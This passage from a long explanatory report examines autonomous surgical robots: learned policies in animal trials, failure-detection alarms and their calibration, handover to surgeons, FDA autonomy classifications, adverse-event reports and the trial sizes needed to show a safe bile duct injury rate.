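The surgeon selected each phase with a keypress instead, and so judged when the grip was good enough to lift the appendix, when the second instrument could approach and when cutting could begin. Within a phase, the policy chose the movements and decided when to request the current.

Yee and colleagues therefore claim shared autonomy and explicitly not full autonomy. SRT-H did more by itself, because it chose its own next task, but it operated only on detached organs. The rabbit trial is evidence that a learned policy can carry out delicate movements in a living body when a surgeon decides what comes next.

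Simulator results suggest that the operations would have gone much worse with the automatic phase predictor. The policy succeeded in 81% of simulated runs when given the correct phase, but in only 25% when it relied on a predictor trained on the demonstration videos. Training the predictor on simulator images raised this only to 38%, so new training images from the right endoscope might not be enough to solve the problem.

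### Lower prediction error, less safe behaviour

Engineers often judge a policy by its prediction error, the average difference between its output and what the surgeon did in recordings not used for training. Measuring this takes few resources and no robot. Yee and colleagues found that relying on prediction error would have led them to choose worse policies.

Their policy processes images with a large network already trained on ordinary pictures. During surgical training, the researchers could freeze this network or let some of its layers, which they call blocks, change. Each row below shows the result of 16 simulator runs. "Full approach" means the policy lifted the appendix, reached the site and closed the jaws without pushing too hard on a trocar.

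| Design | Prediction error | Pushed too hard on a trocar | Full approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All blocks frozen | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| Last block trained | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| Last two trained | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| Last three trained | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| Last four trained | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |
| Last block trained, signals not aligned | 0.138 | 19% | 19% |

As more blocks were trained, the policy predicted the surgeon's movements slightly better but damaged the simulated trocar site far more often. A likely reason is that a more flexible network can fit the recorded situations more closely and still perform badly in the situations its own small errors create.

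The last row, which has the lowest error in the table but also the lowest success rate, has a different explanation. The recordings used to measure the error had the same uncorrected delays as the training data, so a policy that had learned the wrong timing could still have a low error.

The frozen version's good safety record is partly misleading, because its grasps had no measurable depth. But from one trained block to four, safety and success both declined while the error kept falling. With so few simulator runs per design, the exact percentages may not hold in an animal. Researchers should still choose a policy by how it performs when run, even in an imperfect simulator.

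### What the cadaver recordings added

The team also had 533 demonstrations on rabbit cadavers, which are easier to obtain than demonstrations on live animals. To see whether these helped, they trained some policies on the cadaver data and then on the live data, and others on the live data alone. They repeated this with a quarter, half and all of the live demonstrations.

All six policies passed the same set of checks, such as whether they closed the jaws and requested current at the right moments. When trained on a quarter of the live data, policies that had first been trained on cadavers had a 14% lower prediction error. With half or all of the live data, the difference was about 1% or less. Yee and colleagues say that the cadaver data did not change any decisions in live tissue, and conclude that a policy for live tissue must learn from live tissue.

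The test supports a narrower conclusion, that cadaver data made no visible difference on recordings of live surgery once the team had about 400 live demonstrations. Only a policy trained from scratch on live data operated on the rabbits, and the team's own simulator results show that policies with similar errors on recordings can behave very differently when they run. The cadaver data also came from the older sensor unit and from a surgeon cutting with a different instrument, so better-matched cadaver recordings might have helped more.

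### A robot that holds the camera

Gao and colleagues, who published in late September, had their robot move the endoscope while a surgeon removed a pig's kidney. This task lasts for the whole operation but involves no cutting.

Their system contains an explicit task model. One network identifies the phase of the operation, the instruments, and what each instrument is doing to which tissue. To learn which of these matter to surgeons, the researchers tracked senior surgeons' eyes as they performed simulated operations or watched surgical videos. The surgeons looked close to the tip of a clip applier or scissors, but much further from a grasper that was only holding tissue. While exposing and cutting the vessels, they kept looking at them even as the instruments changed.

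The software combines these patterns into a map of where the surgeon is probably looking:

attention at a point ∝ pull of the current actions × usual attention there in this phase.

It then compares the benefit of centring the camera on the peak of this map with the penalty for moving again, and waits if the benefit is too small. The penalties depend on the task, so the camera follows closely during fine dissection and stays back when the surgeon needs a wide view.

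A surgeon with 27 years of experience removed the first pig's kidney in 16 minutes, with the camera under automatic control 90.8% of the time. People intervened only to wipe the lens. A surgeon with five years of experience took 35 minutes on the second pig and needed four manual camera interventions, with the camera under automatic control 76.6% of the time.

For comparison, a surgeon removed the second pig's other kidney in 21.0 minutes while a human assistant held the camera. The robot-assisted operation on the same pig took 35.4 minutes. Gao and colleagues call the increase with the robot modest, but they use a figure of 25.8 minutes, which averages the two robot-assisted operations, including the expert's on a different pig. Lens wiping and the complications in the robot-assisted operation may explain much of the difference on the second pig, but a single pair of operations can't separate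 these causes.

The robot kept the work better centred than the assistant did. While the surgeon freed the kidney from the surrounding tissue, the cutting instrument was near the middle of the picture 78% of the time with the robot and 46% with the assistant. The evidence that the robot also kept the picture steadier is weaker, because it comes from one segment of 80 video frames per condition. The trial also provides no evidence about recovery. Both pigs survived the surgery itself, but the second had lost both kidneys.

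In the second pig, the camera touched the bowel after the network mislabelled what the surgeon was doing. The bowel had swollen and looked like the connective tissue in the training data. When the surgeon held it aside with an ultrasonic scalpel, the network labelled this as cutting connective tissue, an action that calls for a close view. The software had a safeguard against brief errors, but this one lasted too long, and the camera moved in. Someone had to clean the lens and restore the view. Gao and colleagues found no injury, and they plan to make the system hold back when its labels are uncertain.

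## Tests of whether a robot can tell that it is failing

Gao and colleagues plan to make their camera robot hold back when its labels are uncertain. This will protect the bowel only if the network gives low probabilities to its wrong labels. A network trained without images of swollen bowel may label it "connective tissue" with a probability of 95%, because that label fits better than the others.

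### Why confidence is a poor guide to failure

Engineers often judge the confidence of a policy that outputs movements by how much its outputs vary, because the policy doesn't choose between labels. A diffusion policy, for example, produces a chunk of movements from each sample of noise. If 20 samples give nearly the same chunk, the policy counts as confident.

This measure can give false alarms and miss real failures. In the vessel example, a good policy may pass on the left in half the samples and on the right in the other half, so the spread is large although every path is safe. If a policy has in effect learned "cut the tube on the left" and the duct and artery have swapped places, all 20 samples may head for the wrong tube with little spread.

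Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, tested several failure alarms on robots outside surgery. In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box. Their policy succeeded in 91% of attempts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. An alarm based on the spread of the policy's outputs detected only 26% of the failures.

Three other alarms compared the camera image with images from earlier successful runs. With the unfamiliar boxes, they detected every failure but also sounded in every successful run. Such false alarms would be a serious problem in surgery, where each patient's anatomy is new to the robot in some respect.

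### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to be similar on familiar cases, where the data determine the answer, and to differ elsewhere. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble of five networks to control a dVRK that pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. The networks had learned from random movements of a simulated soft box, not from surgeons' demonstrations.

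Five networks each output a movement, and the robot made the average of the five. If the outputs are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 mm, the average is 10 and the variance is 0.4. If they are 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16 mm, the average is still 10 but the variance is 16. In 30 trials, the size of the variance barely separated successes from failures. Its change between the first two steps separated them much better, because the outputs usually converged faster in attempts that succeeded. The researchers therefore made the robot request help unless the variance fell by a set amount.

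They then ran 40 new trials. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of them.

| Disagreement measured in | Failures missed (of 21) | Unnecessary requests (of 19) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 2 | 4 |
| Rotation | 2 | 8 |
| Either | 1 | 9 |

Thompson and colleagues report that success rose from 47.5% to 95% with the position alarm. The higher figure includes 23 trials that a person finished by teleoperation. The robot completed 15 of the 40 trials by itself. It would have completed 19 without the four unnecessary requests for help, and no alarm could raise that number further. The alarm still prevented most of the failures, and it worked on beef with thresholds that the researchers had set on chicken.

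It transferred less well to a two-arm task in which a person controlled one arm and the robot controlled the other. The position alarm sounded in seven of ten trials, although only one needed help. The rotation alarm sounded only in that trial.

### Inconsistent successive actions

A policy that predicts movements in chunks usually makes a new prediction before the robot has carried out all of the last one, so the two overlap. Agia and colleagues' system, Sentinel, compares the overlapping parts. If successive predictions pass a vessel on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, the differences add up and trigger an alarm once they cross a threshold. Sentinel compares many samples from each prediction, so having two good options doesn't by itself trigger the alarm.

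In the box task, this check detected 99% of failures and gave false alarms in 6% of successful runs. But in tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, such as confidently placing an object in the wrong location, it detected only 44%. Agia and colleagues added a vision-language model that assessed from video whether the robot was making progress. Together, the two methods detected 93% of failures. The model took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which may be acceptable when a robot has stalled but is too slow when it is closing scissors.

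The policy built by Su and colleagues also uses inconsistency as a signal. It makes two predictions from slightly different noise and stops a chunk of movements early when they disagree. In one trial, the robot carried out an average of 24 movements per chunk while lifting tissue and 17 while cutting it. The disagreement therefore appeared sooner during cutting, the more difficult stage, but Su and colleagues don't report how many failures it preceded.

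### Detectors trained on labelled errors

Another approach is to train a detector on recordings of errors. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier surgical monitors trained this way. Some also use the current gesture, which helps because a movement that is normal while pulling a thread may be a mistake while driving a needle.

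A detector can learn from labeled examples which deviations matter. A surgeon can label a clip on the wrong tube as an error even if the movement was smooth and the policy's confidence was high. But recordings of good surgery contain few errors, and a detector may miss kinds of error that nobody recorded. Staging errors on phantoms provides more examples, but only of problems that people thought of, as with SRT-H's recovery demonstrations.

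### FoMo-FD: a model of normal execution

Huang and colleagues' own system, FoMo-FD, learns what successful execution looks like and treats large departures from it as failures, so it needs no recorded failures. Its world model predicts what the camera will show after the robot's next few movements.

1. Two networks compress each camera image into 2,048 numbers.
2. The world model takes the last four compressed images and the next four movements that the policy has commanded. From successful demonstrations, it learns which images normally follow.
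3. After the four movements, the software compresses the image that the camera actually recorded.
4. It calculates a score for how unusual that image is, given the earlier images and the commands.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the alarm sounds. Each camera has its own score and threshold.

The score comes from running flow matching backwards. The world model has learned a path from random noise to a plausible next image, so the software starts at the real image and follows the path back to the noise that would have produced it. If the image is abnormal, that noise has extreme values instead of ordinary ones.

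Suppose the image were a single number, the needle's height above the pad. In successful demonstrations, the height after a command to lift averages 10 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The path then turns a noise value ε into a height of 10 + 2ε mm. Following the path backward from a height of 12 mm gives ε = 1, so the score, ε², is 1. If the needle slipped and stayed on the pad, the height is 0 mm, ε is −5 and the score is 25.

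At a stage where the normal height varies more, with a standard deviation of 10 mm, a height of 0 would score only 1. Plain prediction error is the same in both cases because the height is 10 mm from the average in each.

To set the threshold for each task, the researchers ran the trained policy until it had succeeded 19 times, then used the highest score reached in any of those 19 rollouts. This is a form of conformal calibration, which sets a limit from the ranking of past scores without assuming a particular distribution. The policy's successful rollouts had slightly lower and less varied scores than the human demonstrations, so a threshold based on the demonstrations would probably have been too lenient.

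### Four tasks and twenty kinds of failure

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on ACT policies for four tasks. In the two simulated tasks, the robot had to pick up a needle and place a ring over a post. In the two real tasks, a dVRK had to pull back artificial tissue and insert a shunt (a small tube). One operator recorded all the demonstrations, 250 for each simulated task and 100 for each real one.

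The test set had 80 successful rollouts and 320 failures of 20 kinds. The policies produced 90 of the failures themselves, and the researchers caused the other 230, for example by opening the gripper, shifting the tissue, adding a second needle or covering the image with artificial blood. An alarm counted as a detection only if it sounded after the failure had begun, and any alarm during a successful rollout counted as a false alarm.

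With the camera on the instrument (the wrist view), FoMo-FD detected 306 of the 320 failures (95.6%) and gave a false alarm in 2 of the 80 successes (2.5%). The researchers also tested other alarms on the same rollouts.

| What the alarm measures | Failures detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FoMo-FD's score | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| The same score without the commanded movements | 83.4% | 3.8% |
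| How unusual a single image is | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Spread of one policy's movements | 29.4% | 0% |
| Error of the world model's prediction | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| A vision-language model's judgement | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| Uncertainty of the world model's prediction | 4.1% | 0% |

Disagreement among policies did much worse here than in Thompson and colleagues' trials. In the needle task, it detected none of the 20 failures with blood on the image, so three policies with the same obstructed view can evidently agree. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older method, because Huang and colleagues adapted it to different policies and reduced it from five networks to three. They also didn't test Sentinel's check on successive actions. The ranking depends partly on the thresholds. When they reset the thresholds afterwards to allow 5% false alarms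 in each task, the spread of one policy's movements detected 54% of failures, while FoMo-FD's score detected 97%.

FoMo-FD detected 98.7% of the induced failures but only 87.8% of the natural ones, which the policies made unaided and which matter most for judging a policy. Natural failures made up 11 of the 14 it did not detect, and in seven of those 11 the ring missed the post. An instrument that moves normally towards slightly the wrong place may look much like one that is about to succeed. The surgical equivalent is a clip placed a few millimetres from where it should be.

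The camera made an even larger difference. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, FoMo-FD detected only 46.2% of failures. It found all 40 in the tissue task but only 33 of 120 in the ring task, where the sign of failure is a small gap near the instrument's tip. Adding the alarm for unusual single images raised the fixed camera's detection rate to 64.1%, with no false alarms. Instrument cameras are still too bulky for keyhole surgery, so the wrist camera's result depends on a view that a robot inside a patient wouldn't have. An endoscope close to the tissue might do better than the fixed camera, but the tests didn't include one.

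The headline result also came from a fairly lucky training run. Huang and colleagues trained the system four times from different random starting points. In the wrist view, the detection rate averaged 93.4%, and the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7% with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

When the researchers replayed the recordings at their original speed, the wrist alarm sounded an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The average was 0.07 seconds when there was blood on the image and 3.44 seconds when the needle had started in an unusual position. These averages exclude failures that the alarm missed. An instrument moving at 10 mm per second travels about 10 mm in 0.98 seconds.

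### What the guarantee covers

Conformal calibration provides a mathematical guarantee on the false alarm rate. If a new rollout succeeds and comes from the same conditions as the 19 in the calibration set, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20. The alarm sounds only if that score is the highest of the 20, which has a 5% chance of happening.

With N calibration runs, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), so a target of 2.5% needs at least 39 runs. Huang and colleagues aimed for 5% and observed 2.5%, or two false alarms in 80 rollouts. That result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 8.7%.

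The guaranteed 5% limit on false alarms is an average over many calibration sets. In a particular set, all 19 runs may have low scores, which makes the threshold too strict. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. The 5% limit also applies to each camera separately, so if either camera can stop the robot, the limit doubles to 10%.

The guarantee requires the same conditions during calibration and use, which is hard to achieve. The live rabbits' endoscope images differed from the training recordings, and a similar difference between calibration and use would void the guarantee. Before setting a threshold, a hospital would have to decide which patients are similar enough to share it and obtain successful autonomous runs on such patients.

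The guarantee also does not limit missed failures. A disconnected alarm never sounds, so it satisfies any limit on false alarms. Agia and colleagues explain that a guarantee on detection would require failed rollouts as well as successful ones, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) repeats the point. If researchers had 19 failed rollouts and set the threshold low enough to detect them all, the same ranking argument would give at least a 95% chance of detecting the next failure. This would hold only if the next failure came from the same mix as the 19, and the mix of failures in future patients is unknown.

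### One thousand operations

Suppose a robot performs 1,000 operations and fails in 1% of them. At FoMo-FD's headline rates, the alarm detects about 9.6 of the 10 failures. It also sounds in 2.5% of the 990 successful operations, or about 25 times, so only 28% of the alarms indicate real failures. The other rows use less favourable figures from the same tests.

| Rates used | Failures caught (of 10) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
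| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrist view, headline result | 9.6 | 25 | 28% |
| Wrist view, natural failures only | 8.8 | 25 | 26% |
| Wrist view, average of four seeds | 9.3 | 47 | 17% |
| Fixed view, average of four seeds | 4.9 | 31 | 14% |

The share of alarms that are real is low mainly because failures are rare. If the robot failed in 10% of operations, about 81% of alarms would be real at the headline rates. As the robot improves, a larger share of its alarms will therefore be false, and the surgeon may start to dismiss them.

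The example treats an operation as one rollout, but the rollouts in the tests were single short tasks. If an operation has seventeen tasks, each with an independent 2.5% chance of a false alarm, 35% of successful operations would include at least one false alarm. Calibrating on whole operations would avoid this, but it would require a complete successful operation for each calibration run, and the detector might miss more failures because its threshold would be higher.

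### Handing control back to the surgeon

The group that built the suturing robot STAR was working on when to hand over control before most of these detectors existed. *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2019) applies a method for this to cutting along a pattern that blood partly covered. Axel Krieger, who led the research, explained in a University of Maryland article that the method gives control to the surgeon or the robot, whichever can better perform the next step. This comparison is more useful than the robot's confidence alone, because when blood hides the target, the surgeon may not see it any better than the robot does.

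In 2021, the group used a related method to close the vaginal cuff, the opening at the top of the vagina after a surgeon removes the uterus. STAR placed a stitch on its own when its confidence was high and otherwise prompted the operator to adjust the position. On artificial tissue, it placed 85.4% of stitches correctly without help and 98.1% with help on about a quarter of them. If the stitches in the two tests were equally difficult, at least two in five requests were unnecessary, because only about 15% of stitches would have gone wrong without help. The extra requests seem acceptable when an adjustment takes a few seconds. Kam, Wei and colleagues (2023) later planned the stitches to reduce collisions between the tool and the tissue in *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure*, which could prevent some of the errors that require help.

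STAR requests help before it fires the needle, and nothing gets worse while it waits. Thompson and colleagues' robot also requests help early, after its first step. FoMo-FD's alarm usually comes after something has gone wrong. The surgeon then has to notice the alarm, work out what happened and take hold of controls that may not match the instruments' position.

Neither study measured whether a surgeon could take over in time. Thompson and colleagues don't report how long their operators needed, and Huang and colleagues tested latency on recordings, so nobody had to take over. A surgeon's chance of taking over in time probably depends on whether the robot can safely stop by itself. A robot that has missed a needle can hold still for a minute, but if it has torn a vessel, the bleeding continues while it waits. Scissors can close in less than FoMo-FD's average delay, so a cut needs a check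 beforehand, such as a surgeon's confirmation.

Researchers could measure how well surgeons take over from a robot by introducing failures at random moments in a simulator while a surgeon supervises. They would record the time until the surgeon's first useful movement and the damage done by then. The failures should be rare, because a surgeon who expects one every few minutes will be more alert than one who has watched fifty uneventful operations. False alarms should be as common as in the table, so that researchers can see whether surgeons respond more slowly after several of them.

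### Do SRT-H's instructions explain its movements?

A surgeon could take over faster if the robot reported what it was doing and why. SRT-H already generates instructions that describe its next task, such as "place second clip on left tube". Unlike a caption that another program adds afterwards, these instructions are an input to the low-level policy. But if the images alone usually determine the next movement, the text may match what the robot does without influencing it.

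The instruction accuracies of 70% to 97% don't show this, because they measure whether the high-level policy chose the right text. Comparing SRT-H with the version trained without corrective instructions doesn't show it either. Leaving those instructions out of training changes the whole policy, so a difference in performance doesn't show how much the original relies on the words at a given moment.

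A direct test of whether the instructions control the robot's movement would change only the instruction and keep the images the same. Researchers could take 100 saved sets of images in which the gripper is free to move either way and run the low-level policy twice on each, first with "move the left gripper closer to me" and then with the opposite instruction. If the instructions control the movement, the predicted direction should reverse in nearly all 100. If it stays the same in 40, the text doesn't reliably describe how the robot moves in situations like those. The test needs no tissue, and researchers could repeat it for each kind of instruction.

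Even a policy that passed would have shown only that the robot does what the text describes, not why it chose that instruction. A surgeon who reads "cut the left tube" will probably assume that the robot has detected three clips on that tube. But the high-level policy may have learned that cutting comes next whenever scissors are in view, because in the demonstrations the assistants fitted the scissors only after placing the clips.

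To test whether the policy relies on the clips when it decides to cut, researchers could fit the scissors and use a phantom with one clip missing, leaving everything else unchanged. If the policy still chooses "cut the left tube", it is not checking that every clip is in place, and it would be dangerous for the surgeon to assume that it is. Researchers would need to vary which clip is missing, the lighting and the position of the arms, because one correct refusal could have another cause. If the policy refused to cut in all 59 of 59 varied trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its error rate would be 5% for phantoms like those in the test.

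## Hospital records: what is in use and what goes wrong

Some robots already cut tissue in hospitals without a person steering them, following a plan fixed before the cut. Robots that learned from demonstrations do not appear to have operated on patients in any published trial, so hospital records contain no data on how often they fail. The records can be used to estimate how often surgeons injure patients during a given operation, which determines how large a trial of a robot performing that operation would need to be.

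### Which robots act by themselves

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears surgical robots for sale in the United States, says in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that a robotically assisted device is "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". That is true of the da Vinci, including the newest model. In September 2026, Intuitive announced European clearance for da Vinci 5 instruments that let the surgeon feel forces. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that the surgeon still controls the camera and the instruments.

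The FDA has a device class for hip robots that mill the thigh bone to a plan "under user supervision". Lee and colleagues searched the agency's databases and found 49 surgical robots cleared between January 2015 and December 2023.

| Level of autonomy | Robots | With clinical test data | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42 | 13 | The da Vinci |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | A water jet that removes prostate tissue along a planned path |
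| 3 | 3 | 3 | Robots for bone milling, prostate biopsy and hair follicle extraction |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – | – |

This count is almost three years old, but *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, still relies on it. The count covers robot models, not operations, so it doesn't show how many patients Level 3 robots have treated. Reviewers also misread it. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (2026) describes the Level 3 robots as able to suture by themselves, but none of the three does.

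*Surgery 4.0*, published in August 2026, classifies several machines already in clinical use as Level 4. Its examples are lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that mill bone and machines that aim radiation at a target in the brain. The clinician approves the settings or the plan, then watches while the machine treats the tissue. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at Level 3 because they also consider who makes the decisions, though the two papers agree about what the machines do. All three kinds of machine work on a target that stays still or that the machine can locate precisely, which helps explain why a fixed plan works for them and would not work on a gallbladder.

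### Learned software on patients

Machine learning in the operating theatre is used mainly to recognise things in images. The Maestro, made by Moon Surgical, has two arms that hold the camera and instruments during laparoscopic surgery. An optional feature called ScoPilot makes the camera follow the tip of an instrument. According to the clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces, a learned model finds the instrument in the image, and the surgeon chooses which one to follow. Surgical Robotics Technology, a trade publication, reports that surgeons have used the Maestro on more than 1,100 patients. That figure covers all operations with the robot, many of which may not have involved ScoPilot.

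Research on autonomous soft-tissue surgery hasn't gone beyond animals and detached organs, according to a May 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Urology* that Nordqvist cites. Another review, cited by Shahid and colleagues, found no human trials of robots trained by trial and error. Neither finding rules out an unpublished test, and a manufacturer could build a learned component into a product without making this clear. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning on their websites although the FDA summaries didn't mention it.

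### What adverse-event reports contain

Manufacturers and hospitals have to report certain device problems to the FDA, and doctors and patients may report others. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed the reports about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. Of 10,624 reports, 8,061 described malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Typical malfunctions were burnt or broken instrument pieces falling into the patient and electric arcs jumping from instruments. Surgeons steered most of these robots directly, so the study mainly covers mechanical and electrical faults. The FDA still describes most of the reports it receives as malfunctions, generally without an injury.

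More recent concern is about software. A Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products that use AI. At least 115 of these reports (8%) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. It also cites a research letter that linked 60 such devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

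The most serious reports concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations but doesn't move anything itself. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in roughly the system's first three years, and at least 100 in the four years or so after the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people. Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed an instrument in the wrong place. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and both say the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the system, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

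### Why the reports give neither a rate nor a cause

The number of TruDi reports per year rose roughly ninefold. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation didn't change. The reports don't include the number of operations, and nobody knows what share of injuries people report. Suppose the FDA has ten injury reports about a device that surgeons used in 10,000 operations. The injury rate is 0.1% if they reported every injury, and 0.5% if they reported only one in five. If they reported one in five but used the device in 100,000 operations, the rate is 0.05%. The FDA adds that several people may report the same event, which would make the count too high.

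The reports can't establish a cause either, because they describe what happened with the device in use, not what would have happened without it. Sinus surgeons work close to the carotid artery and can injure it with or without a navigation system. The same surgeon performed both operations in the stroke lawsuits, so those two cases can't show whether the strokes were due to the software, the surgeon's technique, the patients' anatomy or chance. To judge whether TruDi showed the surgeon the wrong position, investigators would need a log of the positions it displayed and a scan showing where the instrument was.

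Even a manufacturer's investigation may leave the cause of a reported failure in dispute. The Tuoi Tre News article describes 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

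An autonomous robot could produce much better records than these. It could save every image, instruction and movement, and record each time the surgeon took over. The hospital would also know how many operations the robot had performed. The existing reports are still useful as warnings, because ten allegations of the same unusual error are a good reason to examine a device, even if they can't be used to calculate how often the error happens.

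### How often surgeons injure the bile duct

Gallbladder removal is a better standard of comparison, because researchers have followed large numbers of patients. The main danger is an injury to the main bile duct, usually because the surgeon mistakes it for the cystic duct. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) compared about a million US Medicare patients. Within a year, 0.7% of those who had robotic surgery needed an operation to repair the bile duct, compared with 0.2% of those who had laparoscopic surgery. Surgeons often quote an injury rate of 0.3% to 0.5% for the laparoscopic operation, but the figure depends partly on whether a study counts minor injuries.

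The robotic figure of 0.7% also shows how much adverse-event reports leave out. Alemzadeh and colleagues found about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 robotic procedures of all kinds, or 0.08%. In the Medicare data, this one complication of one operation was more than eight times as common. Most surgeons would have no reason to report a misidentified duct as a device problem, because they would not think of it as one.

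Whether the robot itself raises the risk is disputed. Porter, Jorge and colleagues, in *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a white paper for the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, discuss several explanations:

- Surgeons were still learning. Studies put the learning curve at 20 to 48 operations, and more recent reports give lower injury rates.
- The clear, steady view may make surgeons overconfident. In 50 public videos of robotic gallbladder removal, raters found that only four surgeons had properly achieved the critical view of safety.
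- Surgeons using a robot less often check the anatomy by injecting dye and taking X-rays (4.8% of operations, compared with 9.1% for laparoscopic surgery).
- Billing codes, the basis of many large comparisons, don't record how difficult each operation was.

Differences between patients would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Suppose the injury rate is 1% for difficult gallbladders and 0.1% for easy ones, whichever method the surgeon uses. Two-thirds of the robotic patients would then have to be difficult cases to produce an overall rate of 0.7%, compared with one in nine of the laparoscopic patients to produce 0.2%. Inexperience seems a more plausible explanation for at least part of the gap, since injury rates rose when the laparoscopic operation was new, in the early 1990s, and later fell below those of open surgery.

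Porter and colleagues also cite two series of robotic operations in which surgeons used a fluorescent dye to see the ducts. One had no bile duct injuries in 184 operations (one-sided 95% upper limit on the injury rate, 1.6%), and the other had no major ones in 676 (upper limit, 0.44%). If the true rate were 0.7%, 676 operations without an injury would happen less than 1% of the time, so the larger series is good evidence that some surgeons do better than the Medicare average, but it doesn't show that they do better than laparoscopic surgeons. Several of the white paper's authors, including Porter, report financial ties to Intuitive.

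### A thousand operations without an injury

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's injury rate is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 operations without an injury, by the same calculation used for SRT-H's eight gallbladders. A robot with a 0.3% injury rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 998 operations without an injury (0.997⁹⁹⁸). If injuries do occur, the trial has to be larger.

| Injuries during the trial | Operations needed to show a rate below 0.3% |
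| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,580 |
| 2 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 3,050 |

A good robot could easily fail the smallest of these trials, which requires 1,000 operations without an injury. A robot with a true injury rate of 0.2%, the same as the laparoscopic rate in the Medicare data, would pass only 14% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass 37% of the time. A trial of 3,050 operations that allowed up to four injuries would be fairer, because a robot with a true rate of 0.1% would pass it 81% of the time.

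Comparing the robot directly with surgeons takes even more patients. If the robot injured 0.6% of patients and surgeons injured 0.3%, researchers would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

SRT-H operated on eight detached gallbladders, fewer than 1% of the number of operations in the smallest trial, and STAR and Yee and colleagues' robot each operated on only four live animals. The researchers were testing whether the robots could do the task at all, for which a few animals are enough. None of these experiments could have measured a bile duct injury rate in patients.

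The 0.3% also covers the whole operation, including the dissection that exposes the ducts. According to Porter and colleagues, injuries often happen because the surgeon misreads the anatomy during that step. A person did the dissection before SRT-H started. If a surgeon still did it in a clinical trial, the surgeon would cause some of the injuries, and the robot's injury rate from clipping and cutting would have to be well below 0.3% to keep the total within the limit.

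In an early trial, a surgeon would almost certainly supervise the robot and could stop it before a wrong cut. That would protect patients, but the injury rate would then understate how often the robot makes mistakes. If the surgeon caught nine wrong cuts in ten, a robot that tried to cut the wrong duct in 3% of operations would injure 0.3% of patients. The researchers should count the cuts that the surgeon prevented as well as the injuries. Because prevented errors would be more common than injuries, a few hundred operations might be enough to show that a robot is not ready.

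### Approval without a large trial

US rules don't necessarily require anything like 1,000 operations. Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues found, 44 reached the market through the 510(k) route. This requires the manufacturer to show, largely through tests that don't involve patients, that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data. Each new device can serve as the comparison for the next, so small changes can add up to a very different machine without any clinical trial. Lee and colleagues note speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots may have to go through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. That would give better evidence but cost more, which could keep smaller companies out.

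The FDA may also have less capacity to examine such devices than it did. Former and current staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the FDA's main review units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesperson said the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

### When the manufacturer retrains the model

A manufacturer can change a learned model after approval by training it on new data, but in the United States a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. The exception is a change covered by a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA approves the plan along with the device, so the manufacturer needs no new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA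 Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI software is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

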